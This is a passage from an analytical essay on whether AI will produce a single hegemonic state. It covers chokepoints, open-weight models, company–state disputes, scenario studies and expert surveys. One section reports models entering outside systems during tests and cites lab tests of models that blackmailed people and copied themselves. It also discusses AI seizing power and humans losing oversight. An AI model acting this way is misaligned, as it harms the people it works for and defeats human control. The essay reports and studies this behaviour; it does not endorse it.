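Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that middle powers can preserve a real choice of technology by forming a coalition, although none can match the United States or China alone. Between them, Europe, Japan and South Korea make ASML's lithography machines, most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and many of its industrial robots. But a coalition would be hard to hold together, because Washington can offer any one member better access to American AI than the rest. Britain's early access to Mythos, for example, was valuable partly because France and Germany didn't get it.

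Saran (2026), in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, argues that Britain can't rely on allies and should develop more of the technology itself, from chips to software. Matching the frontier would be very expensive, but running an existing open-weight model as a fallback would cost much less. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, fits on 24 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At about $30,000 a chip, a government could buy 10,000 of them for $300 million and run roughly 400 copies, each serving many people at once. Buildings and power would cost extra. Hospitals and ministries could then keep working if Washington cut off access to American models.

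A company can't switch off a model after publishing its weights, and a country that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send any data to China. In Farrell and Newman's terms, China gives up the ability both to watch other countries and to cut them off when its companies publish their weights. It still gains, because American threats to withhold models lose some of their force. This protection may not last, since Leicht thinks Chinese companies are retreating from publishing models. A government could keep the weights it had already downloaded, but they would soon be out of date.

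### How long does it take to build around a chokepoint?

Fishman warns that each use of a chokepoint gives other countries a reason to find a way around it. Building an alternative is worthwhile if *pL* > *C*, where *p* is the chance of a cutoff in a given year, *L* is what the cutoff would cost and *C* is the yearly cost of the alternative. If losing American models would cost a country $20 billion and an alternative costs $1 billion a year, *p* has to exceed 5 percent. A government that had put the risk at 1 percent might put it at 10 percent after an episode like the one in June, even if it believed that Washington meant no harm. The guarantee that Reiners wants Washington to give would lower *p* again if Europeans believed it.

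Countries with a reason to build their own supply may also need to support producers when prices fall. China restricted rare-earth exports to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japan responded by financing Lynas, an Australian producer, and over the next decade cut its dependence on Chinese supplies from about 90 percent to about 60. But prices collapsed after the crisis, and Molycorp, the main American producer, went bankrupt in 2015. China continued to dominate refining and restricted exports again in 2025. That year the Pentagon bought a stake in another American producer, MP Materials, and guaranteed it a minimum price so that cheap Chinese supplies could not bankrupt it too.

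The time needed to build an alternative differs greatly from layer to layer, and so does the time before a cutoff hurts.

| What a state withholds | How soon it hurts | How long an alternative takes |
|---|---|---|
| Models reached over the internet | Hours | Days or weeks to switch to a weaker model; about 2 to 8 months for Chinese labs to catch up |
| Cloud services | Hours or days | Roughly 1 to 3 years to build data centres, if foreign chips are available |
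| AI chips | Years | More than 12 years so far for China, which is still far behind |
| Advanced lithography machines | Years | 18 years for ASML, from first prototype to mass production; China hopes for working chips between 2028 and 2030 |
| Refined rare earths | Weeks or months | 2 years by the US Treasury secretary's estimate; 9 years for a typical new mine |

A cutoff is most useful for winning concessions if it hurts soon and the target would need years to replace what it lost. Of the five, only rare earths clearly meet both conditions now, which helps explain why Washington gave ground in 2025. A model cutoff hurts at once, but most users can switch to a model a few months behind. Winter-Levy and Leicht also point out that few essential services rely on frontier AI yet.

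A country that could buy no more chips would fall behind gradually, because it would keep the ones it had. If everyone else's computing power doubled each year, its own would fall to an eighth of its former relative size in three years. That is a serious loss, but the country would have time to smuggle chips, rent computing power and build chips of its own. Control of chips therefore does more to help the United States stay ahead than to make other governments obey it.

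AGI could change this by making the best models much harder to replace. If a country's hospitals, banks and armies ran on American AGI, and the nearest substitute was years behind instead of months, losing access would harm them within hours. The United States would then have a stronger chokepoint than China has with rare earths. But this would require the American lead to keep widening and competitors to stop publishing models that are nearly as good. As far as is publicly known, neither has happened yet.

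Advanced AI could also shorten the times in the table, probably first for the country that had it. An American AGI might help design magnets that need no rare earths, or lithography machines that need no Dutch supplier. The factories would still take years to build, but that country could expect to need its suppliers less over time. The Netherlands and South Korea may therefore get better terms by bargaining for access now, while American companies still have to buy from them.

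## Could the result be a world in which no state is hegemon?

Washington was able to cut foreigners off from Anthropic's best models in June 2026 only because Anthropic obeyed. A state that leads in AI can use its lead abroad only while it controls the companies and systems behind that lead. No state would be hegemon if companies held that control themselves, if dangerous capabilities spread to more groups than anyone could police, if AI systems escaped human direction, or if several states agreed to share control. A small group might also seize power inside the leading country, which would then be as strong as before but governed very differently.

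### Do companies rival states?

Ian Bremmer, who founded the consultancy Eurasia Group, argued in 2021 that the world was becoming "technopolar", with a handful of technology companies rivalling states for influence. In *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question*, he gives the war in Ukraine as an example. When Russia invaded in 2022, Elon Musk's company SpaceX sent terminals for its Starlink satellite service, which kept the country online. Musk later refused to extend coverage to Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships, and the Pentagon could not change his mind.

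AI companies have more money than SpaceX had then. Four American companies planned to invest $650 billion in 2026, about two thirds of what the American military spent in 2025.

But companies operate under laws that governments write and enforce, and only states can legitimately use force, as Stephen Walt of Harvard argues in an extract in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won't Remake the Global Order* (2021). Drezner, in *"Technopolarity" Is Not a Thing*, adds that Washington restricted chip sales to China even though this hurt companies such as Apple and Intel. He thinks people underestimate how much companies depend on states. SpaceX earns a large share of its revenue from the American government, and in 2023 the Pentagon took over paying for some of Ukraine's Starlink service.

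The nearest historical case of a company with the powers of a state is probably the East India Company. It ruled much of India, and by 1803 its army of about 260,000 was roughly twice the size of Britain's. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after a rebellion. In the meantime the company's conquests added to British power, so such a company does not necessarily weaken the hegemon it belongs to. It does so if it has aims of its own that the government can't stop it from pursuing.

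### Who decided about code-breaking research?

A dispute in late 2026 gives a rough test of whether Washington can stop its AI companies. Encryption protects bank transfers and private messages with mathematical problems that would take too long to solve. The National Security Agency (NSA) makes and breaks codes for the American government. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the agency they were making much faster progress on this mathematics than expected. They had not cracked encryption, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power.

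The NSA then reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and wanted them to leave any further work to a small team that would coordinate closely with the agency (Faisal, 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei reports that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the results.

The companies answered on December 5, in a joint statement that Anthropic (2026) published. They announced no pause, and argued that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. But they had restricted access to their findings, were keeping their methods secret, and had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. Anthropic did publish some of its work on the subject. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks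 on a digital signature scheme and on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Faisal reports that on November 30 the company published four papers on a theoretical attack on new cryptographic standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic may have held back the weaknesses it reported to the government because officials wanted it to, or because those weaknesses were more dangerous.

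It is unclear who gave way, and VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies paused. OpenAI's chief research officer had told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on problems that could break encryption, but outsiders can't tell whether that was OpenAI's own idea. DiMolfetta (2026), in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats*, reports that the NSA did not say whether it had made the request. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, reports that the agency pushed back on the story.

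Three other disputes from 2026 help to interpret this one. In February, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of its technology. *A Guide to the Pentagon's Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (Metz, 2026) notes that Anthropic was then the only company whose AI the Pentagon could use on classified systems. The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came in June. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that later that month the White House asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved.

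| What the government wanted | How it pressed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| "All lawful uses" of Anthropic's AI | An ultimatum, then a "supply chain risk" label | Refused |
| No foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A legal order | Shut off both models for everyone |
| A limited release of GPT-5.6 | A request | Complied |
| A pause in cryptography research | A reported request | Restricted some findings but announced no pause |

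The one legal order in the table, a Commerce Department letter telling a single company that it needed a licence, got an immediate result. Washington did not need a new law or military force. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to extend export controls to AI models and access to them. Companies may also go along with a request because they expect an order if they refuse. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited preview was the best way to get GPT-5.6 widely released as soon as possible, The Information reports.

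Washington is weaker at finding out what the companies know, and it can't forbid a discovery it hasn't heard about. The NSA learned of the encryption weaknesses because the companies reported them. In June, according to an official's account in Defense One (2026), the agency's red teams, who attack systems to find their weak points, lost access to Mythos because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's programme for selected organisations.

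Officials are trying to change this. VandeHei reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. In public, though, Washington still relies on voluntary safety commitments, whose terms Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia made these commitments in September (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

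American companies make many globally important decisions, but mostly because the government lets them. That could change if a company built superintelligence before officials understood what it had. Until then, the government still has power over the company, because police and soldiers can enter its data centres and it depends on electricity, visas for its staff and money for their salaries.

### What if too many groups could do great harm?

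Power could also spread beyond the large companies. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) argues that AGI could shift power to individuals, small groups or AI systems as well as between states. Criminals or terrorists might use it to design new weapons of mass destruction. The makers of open-weight models build in safeguards, but users can remove some of them with a little further training. Thieves might also steal the weights of closed models.

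So far the best evidence comes from hacking. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, arguing that AI is making advanced hacking cheaper and more accessible (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell security products, but these abilities are spreading. Washington barred foreigners from Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, and less than five months later anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched it on three simulated networks.

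A rough calculation shows why wide access is hard to police. Suppose 10,000 groups could cause a disaster and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one disaster is about 63 percent a year. If police and spies stop 99 percent of the groups, it falls to about 1 percent. But if there are a million such groups, stopping 99 percent of them leaves 10,000, and the chance is 63 percent again. To keep the risk the same, the authorities have to cut the share of groups they miss a hundredfold each time the number of groups grows a hundredfold.

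Deterrence would help less than it does between states, because a government can't threaten to retaliate against a group it can't identify. A hegemon would also have less to offer its allies if it could no longer protect them from such groups.

Still, the ability to black out a city doesn't enable a group to collect taxes there, let alone set the terms of world trade. American hegemony survived the attacks of September 11, 2001, and in some respects the United States used its power more freely afterwards. The strongest states can also defend themselves with AI, often before attackers have AI that is as capable. Earlier fears of this kind proved exaggerated. John F. Kennedy warned in 1963 that a president in the 1970s might face 15 to 25 nuclear-armed countries, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

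Nuclear weapons were easier to contain than AI cyberweapons, because few countries can make the enriched uranium or plutonium a bomb needs, whereas a hacker needs only an AI model and some chips. Biological weapons fall between the two, since AI can help with the design but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

Widespread danger might even make other countries want a hegemon. Protection from such attacks would be a public good in Kindleberger's terms, and small states might welcome a leader able to provide it, though they would have to accept more American inspection and surveillance in return. The danger would lead to a world without a hegemon only if the attackers could outmatch the strongest states as well as the weak ones, or if nobody trusted the United States enough to let it do the policing.

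### What if nobody controls the AI?

Negele and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose control of AGI. In active loss of control, a system with harmful goals seizes power. In passive loss of control, people come to depend on AI so heavily that they can no longer oversee it. Either way, a state might gain nothing from building AGI first.

Several models broke into real computer systems in 2026 without their developers intending it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and that OpenAI later said it could have reacted sooner. Anthropic disclosed four cases between July and September in which Claude models entered outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic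 judged that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real but had not tried to hide what they did.

These incidents are evidence that developers can't yet reliably keep their models within set limits or always notice quickly when a model crosses them, but not that AI is trying to take over. In Anthropic's cases, people had asked the models to hack, and the models attacked the wrong targets. Negele and colleagues cite more worrying behaviour from laboratory tests, including models that used blackmail when their goals were threatened and models that made hidden copies of themselves. Researchers designed those tests to provoke such behaviour, so the results provide little evidence of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

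Active loss of control would require much more than a break-in. A system would have to keep itself running on chips and electricity that people control, while governments tried to find and stop it. Visible failures also give developers a chance to fix the problem before their models become more capable. The danger is greater if a government fears falling behind and so keeps using a system it distrusts.

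People could lose control of AI passively, without any rebellion, if it did more work than they could check. Defense One reports that Tim Kosiba of the NSA said the agency's use of AI will always require a human to "double-, triple-check" it. If an AI system made a million judgments a day and each took ten minutes to review, checking every one once would take about 21,000 people working eight-hour days, and checking each three times would take more than 60,000. An agency in that position would probably check a sample and trust the rest, and a rival that checked fewer could act faster.

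A country far along in this process might still look like a hegemon from abroad. It would have the largest economy, and its fleets would still patrol the oceans, but its elected leaders would be approving plans they could not judge.

If an active loss of control mainly damaged the country that built the AI, a more cautious rival could take the lead. The world would be left without a hegemon only if the damage reached every major power, or if all of them gradually handed over their decisions to AI.

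### Would a leader share control?

The philosopher William MacAskill and others at Forethought have considered whether governments should build AGI together. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), described as a work in progress, starts from the possibility that the first AGI project becomes a world government without anyone planning it. The people who run the project decide whose instructions the AGI follows. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, those people might soon command systems able to disarm other states or stop them from building their own.

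Forethought argues that this possibility makes certain features of a project more desirable, without claiming that they are best overall:

- Governments should lead the project, because companies have never had to govern political power.
- Several democracies should run it together, so that if one of them became authoritarian the others could resist.
- The arrangement should be temporary, since people will be better at designing a permanent one once they have AGI to help.
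- Each country's share of the votes should be fixed, because a country might otherwise use AI to create millions of new citizens, possibly digital ones, and outvote the rest.
- Countries outside the project should get large benefits and credible assurances that it won't violate their sovereignty.

The case for leaving out most of the world is weaker than the rest. Forethought argues that going from one ruler to 100 million people with a say is an increase of eight orders of magnitude, while going from there to eight billion adds less than two. This may be a reasonable way to measure the variety of moral views in government, but it is a poor measure of fairness because it makes excluding several billion people look like a minor loss. Forethought's more practical argument is that the United States would have to give up a lot of power in a global democracy and would probably refuse.

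The voting formula would determine how much power the United States gave up in a smaller coalition. If votes were proportional to economic output, the United States would have almost half of them in the allied bloc from Davidson's calculation, and could win with any one partner. If votes were proportional to population, it would have about a third and would need more votes from its partners.

Forethought cites Intelsat, which governments set up in 1964 to run communications satellites, as a model for a temporary agreement. The American member began with 61 percent of the votes, but the permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 limited every member to 40 percent. This is somewhat encouraging because the United States accepted a smaller role in an industry it had dominated, though sharing satellites did not put its security at risk.

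The leading country might share AGI because it still needed the partners that supply its machines, chips and memory. A joint project would include those partners and give fewer countries a reason to sabotage it. A government unsure of staying ahead might also prefer a guaranteed half of the votes in a joint project to a gamble on sole control.

That argument is strongest while the race is close, but a government confident of winning will see little reason to share. More members also mean more spies and slower decisions. In the summer of 2026, Washington would not guarantee the European Union access to American models, so it is unlikely to offer votes on how to build them.

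China would be harder still to include. The American plan of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control failed partly because the United States would give up its bombs only once controls were in place, while the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first. An AGI agreement would face the same dispute over which step comes first. It would also be harder to inspect, because judging what a model can do is harder than counting bombs.

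Even a signed agreement might not hold, because if most of the data centres were in Texas and Virginia, American soldiers could take them over regardless of the voting rules. Partners would be safer if the project spread its chips across several countries and no single member could run the AGI alone.

If a joint project did work, it might look more like the bargain Ikenberry describes, in which a leader accepts limits in return for consent, than like the end of American hegemony. Countries outside the project would notice less difference than its members would. Brazil or Nigeria would face a dominant bloc instead of a dominant state, and would have no vote in either.

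### What if a small group captured the winner?

The United States could win the race to AGI and still lose its form of government to a coup. Coups usually need many people to cooperate, and fail when enough of them refuse. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, soldiers entered the parliament, but many held back. Lawmakers got inside and voted 190 to 0 against the decree, and the president gave in about six hours after declaring it.

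AGI could do the work of the soldiers and officials who can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Negele and colleagues describe systems with unwavering loyalty to one leader or company chief, a loyalty their makers might hide until they needed it. Better alignment, meaning success in getting AI to do what its operators want, would make such a coup easier because the plotters need obedient AI.

They also describe a slower version, in which AI replaces most workers, so wages collapse and income goes to the owners of chips and models. People whose labour nobody needs can't strike, and a government that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to listen to them.

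The evidence for an AI-enabled coup is still mostly theoretical, as Negele and colleagues acknowledge, and so are the safeguards against one. The rivalry between Washington and the AI companies gives some protection. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon, and the government can shut off a company's models in an evening, so neither side can easily use the best AI to seize power alone. More recently, Bremmer has worried that the two sides will merge. By 2025 he had concluded that some technology leaders who once wanted to escape the state were trying to capture it. If they succeeded, the companies and the government would no longer check each other.

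Whether the result would still be American hegemony depends on which part of the definition matters most. Dominance can outlive free institutions. Augustus became Rome's sole ruler in 27 BC, and Rome dominated the Mediterranean for about four more centuries. An American autocracy with the best AI could likewise control the oceans and cut other countries off from its models.

A United States whose ruler had escaped the limits set by Congress, courts and elections would have more trouble keeping the privileges that rest on trust, such as the dollar's role. Allies accept American leadership partly because those institutions limit what a president can do to them. Such a ruler could not credibly promise to respect limits abroad. The country might be stronger than ever, but other states would obey it mainly out of fear.

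## What do scenario studies, exercises and expert surveys find?

Scenario studies combine the possibilities in earlier sections into complete futures. Their writers make assumptions, such as how fast rivals can copy a breakthrough, and work out who would lead if those assumptions held. This can show which assumptions change the answer, but not how likely any future is. For example, *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) offers five scenarios to help governments decide under deep uncertainty.

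### Which futures leave a hegemon?

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) describe eight futures that differ in how many actors develop AGI and in who gains power from it. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, interviewed 26 AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised the drafts. They chose extreme outcomes over probable ones because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparing for it.

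| Who gains | Several actors develop AGI | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| American adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Three of these futures have a plausible hegemon. In The New '90s, the United States is more than a year ahead in building AGI and years ahead in using it, and decides who else gets access. In the coalition scenario, it leads a group of democracies but needs their help to keep chips from its rivals. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins influence across Latin America, Africa and the Middle East by selling surveillance technology, building infrastructure and sharing computing power, while unemployment and disinformation turn the United States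 inward.

Another three scenarios have no hegemon. In Cold War 2, two roughly equal powers each try to lock other countries into their own AI. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for China because they compare each country's power with its position before AGI, when the United States had a clear lead. In The Wild Frontier, AGI is so cheap that corporations, criminals and small states all have it. In The AGI Coup, the AI systems themselves take control.

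The last two scenarios leave the question open. In The Corked Bottle, the United States and China sign a treaty restricting AGI after a serious accident and then both cheat on it, so the ranking of states depends mostly on other things. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears falling behind for good and takes drastic action, perhaps over Taiwan, but the scenario doesn't specify who would win the war.

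Three of the eight scenarios have a hegemon, but that doesn't mean the chance of one is three in eight, because the table lists each scenario once, whether its chance is 1 percent or 50 percent. The 26 interviews don't add much support either, because the interviewees saw four earlier scenarios and not the final eight.

Jake Sullivan, who was Joe Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems for the American government, also describe eight futures, but they derive them by combining the answers to three yes-or-no questions. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) ask whether AI will reach superintelligence rather than level off for a long time, whether rivals will find breakthroughs hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier.

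| | China races | China holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | An arms race whose winner could lead for good | An American "unipolar AI moment" |
| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | Superintelligence spreads to many actors | A brief American lead |
| **Limited AI, hard to copy** | A long contest in innovation | A comfortable American lead |
| **Limited AI, easy to copy** | A contest to spread products abroad | AI resembles earlier technologies, such as 5G |

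The United States has a clear lead in three of the eight worlds, all of them ones where China holds back. No world starts with China ahead, although Sullivan and Feldman consider that Beijing might win the arms race. They wrote the scheme to help Washington choose policies, and their choice of worlds reflects that purpose.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) finds a much narrower set of outcomes. It assumes that governments do not agree on a way to prevent dangerous AI, and concentrates on the case in which AI takes over most AI research. The superpowers then race for superintelligence, with one of three results: one superpower gains permanent dominance, a losing country attacks before it is too late, or people lose control of the AI. Only the first outcome leaves a state in charge, and that state would not need anyone's consent.

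### Which assumptions change the outcome?

Pavel and colleagues built their scenarios with a RAND technique called assumption-based planning, in which planners list a plan's assumptions and look for signs that any of them are failing. They state the assumptions behind each scenario, so readers can change one or two and see which other scenario results.

| Starting point | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
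| Cold War 2 | AGI becomes cheap to build | The Wild Frontier |
| Coalition of democracies | AI favours attackers, and the United States stops needing its allies' supplies | The New '90s |
| The New '90s | Developers can't control what they have built | The AGI Coup |
| The New '90s | China decides to act before the American lead becomes permanent | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The New '90s appears in three of the four rows, which suggests that American dominance depends on many conditions. Some of them are not met at present. Public American models lead by well under a year, and American companies still depend on Taiwan for their best chips.

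The ease of copying AI matters in all three studies, but "copying" covers several things. Sullivan and Feldman point out that rivals may find a model easy to reproduce but the hardware, data centres and skilled people behind it much harder to match. That is roughly the situation now, so a single yes-or-no answer about whether AI is easy to copy would miss this difference.

The December 2025 model, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, depends on this assumption more than the others do. It treats access to AI capabilities as the one factor that "overwhelmingly determines geopolitical outcomes". If the best AI also improves fastest, the leader's advantage can only grow, and the three endings follow fairly naturally. But if the follower copies quickly enough, the gap can close, as it did in some of RAND's growth simulations. Two superpowers might then reach superintelligence at about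 the same time, an outcome the model doesn't list.

It also claims that geopolitics is easier to predict if AI advances quickly than if it levels off. That is true in the model because nothing else matters once AI advances quickly, but it is disputed whether alliances, factories and public opinion would really stop mattering.

China's intentions depend more on the other questions than the second table implies. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing almost immediately if the United States reached superintelligence, so the unipolar moment might not last long. They recommend thinking in probabilities, and a made-up example shows how much this dependence matters. Suppose superintelligence has a 40 percent chance, breakthroughs have a 30 percent chance of being hard to copy, and China has a 50 percent chance of holding back. If these are independent, the unipolar moment has a 6 percent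 chance. If China's chance of holding back drops to 10 percent once superintelligence is within reach, the chance of the unipolar moment falls to 1.2 percent, and the chance of the arms race rises from 6 percent to nearly 11 percent.

The two sets of eight futures also disagree about what it would mean for China to hold back and concentrate on adopting AI. Sullivan and Feldman think China would then have mostly left the lead to the United States, although it could still compete hard for foreign markets. In Pavel and colleagues' scenario Authoritarian Advantage, China wins by concentrating on adoption. They place the scenario in the row for a single leading developer, but China's advantage comes from robots in factories and AI throughout government, much as Ding's account of earlier technologies would predict.

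That scenario also rests on a weaker assumption, that AGI would suit dictatorships. Dictators get bad information because their subordinates are afraid of them, and Pavel and colleagues suggest that a loyal and truthful AI adviser could fix this. But loyalty and truthfulness could easily conflict. A government that trained its AI never to question the leadership might end up with an adviser that tells leaders what they want to hear. Pavel and colleagues also recall that many Western intellectuals once wrongly feared that Soviet central planning would outperform markets.

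Middle powers have even less control over which future they get. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* finds little they could do to stop a race. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could delay one by withholding supplies, but the paper predicts that superpowers would replace those suppliers in "a handful of years". ASML's history suggests that this would take longer, unless AI speeds up the work. A nuclear-armed middle power could threaten war, but its red line would be vague and it would have no milder step to take first.

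The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies with one superpower and hopes that it wins. For a good result, that superpower has to develop advanced AI first, keep control of it, avoid a war with its rival and then respect its ally's sovereignty. If a government gave the first condition a 60 percent chance and each of the others an 80 percent chance, the chance of a good result would be about 31 percent.

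### What if leaders believe that coming first is decisive?

Pavel and colleagues point out in *Mushroom Cloud Computing* that China's perception of the American lead could cause a war even if AGI turned out to be less useful than both sides thought.

RAND has tested how such beliefs affect advice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of Two Moonshots, an exercise led by someone playing the national security adviser. Participants first learned from intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party would spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company said it had already crossed a threshold that amounted to AGI and asked for government support. The participants had to recommend what the president should do.

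Participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's normal procedures. Those who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to slow China down or speed America up, while those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

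The exercise can't prove that the belief caused the advice, because someone who already favours confronting China may find it easier to believe in a first-mover advantage. RAND could test this by telling some groups that the advantage would last and others that it would fade. Still, the link is plausible, and participants recognised the problem themselves: they wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether a lead in AGI would last.

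The Chinese programme in the exercise cost less than a third of what four American companies planned to invest in 2026. The sum participants were reacting to would alarm Washington mainly because a rival government was spending it on a deadline.

How much rivals can see of each other's progress also matters. In the December 2025 model, an attack becomes likely if the losing side can tell that it is losing, so a leader has a reason to hide its work. Hendrycks and colleagues, who propose deterrence by sabotage, instead want data centres that rivals can inspect. Inspection could help early in a race, when it might show that nobody is close to a decisive lead, but later it might show that somebody is.

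### What do experts expect?

Unlike scenario studies, surveys collect experts' judgments of likelihood. The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, put the most direct question about hegemony to 447 experts from 72 countries in late 2025. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7 percent expected the United States to be the dominant power in 2036 and 4 percent expected China. Around nine in ten expected a bipolar or multipolar world.

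Fifty-eight percent of these respondents expected AGI by 2036. Even if everyone who foresaw a dominant power was in that group, about 47 percent of all respondents must have expected AGI without American or Chinese dominance. Many people who expect AGI by then therefore don't assume it will produce a single dominant power. This doesn't contradict the December 2025 model, which is about superintelligence, and some respondents may have expected AGI to arrive too late to change much by 2036.

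Respondents to the Atlantic Council's survey were split over who would lead in technology, with 47 percent choosing the United States and 44 percent China. Nearly three quarters expected the United States to remain the leading military power, while 58 percent expected China to be the top economic power. The Council's economists Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin think the majority is very likely wrong about the economy. They calculate that at 2025 growth rates China would not overtake the United States in nominal GDP until 2041. Respondents may have been thinking of manufacturing or purchasing power, where China is already ahead.

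The survey also found that 70 percent of those who expected the United States to lead militarily thought it would keep its alliances and partnerships in Europe, Asia and the Middle East, compared with 49 percent of those who expected another power to lead. Even in the first group, nearly a third doubted that the United States would keep these alliances, which are one of the main privileges of hegemony.

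The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) asked more specifically about AI. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power by 2035* analyses 362 responses from April 30 to June 16, 2026. Forty-six percent expected two or three actors to be able to build frontier AI in 2035, and 54 percent expected dozens. Only 10 percent answered near the middle of the scale. In a companion article, *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal suggest that the first group expects ever larger and costlier models, while the second expects breakthroughs that make good models cheap.

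The narrow majority who expected wide spread depends on the age mix of the sample. Of those who gave their age, 41 percent were 65 or older, and only 32 percent of that group expected concentration, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49 and 53 percent of those aged 50 to 64. If the oldest group had been a fifth of the sample and the other two had been two fifths each, 52 percent would have expected concentration. Of those who gave demographic details, 84 percent were based in North America, so the survey provides little evidence of what experts in China or India think. That could matter, because respondents from the Global South in the Atlantic Council's survey rated China's future power higher than others did.

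The question was also ambiguous, because the questionnaire, CFR's *AI and the Next Global Order*, put "2-3 actors" at one end of the scale and "dozens of actors" at the other without saying whether to count companies or countries. Someone who expected ten companies in two countries to build frontier models would have had no obvious place to put the slider, even though that outcome would be very concentrated as far as hegemony is concerned.

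Respondents agreed much more about rules. Over 80 percent expected international AI governance to be closer to fragmented than coherent in 2035. CFR calls a world of concentrated capability and fragmented governance "Contested Hegemony", and the responses imply that at least a quarter of respondents expected something like it. The name is a little misleading, since a state that can't get others to follow common rules lacks half of what makes a hegemon. At least a third expected "Fragmented Multipolarity", in which governance is fragmented and capability is spread out.

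Respondents thought a deal between the United States and China was the most likely source of a binding agreement. Such a deal looks more likely now than it did, since CNAS notes that the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. More than 70 percent of respondents also thought a serious accident would make governance more coherent, and the treaty in The Corked Bottle follows such an accident.

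Seventy-five percent of respondents expected non-state actors to gain leverage over states, and nearly 70 percent named frontier labs as the non-state actors that would gain the most leverage from AI. The survey closed four days after Washington ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners from its best models, so most respondents had probably answered before they saw how quickly a government could make a lab comply.

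When CFR also asked what would change respondents' minds, more than 65 percent said that a major open-source release at the frontier would spread capability more widely. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has since come within about two months of the best closed models, but it is not at the frontier.
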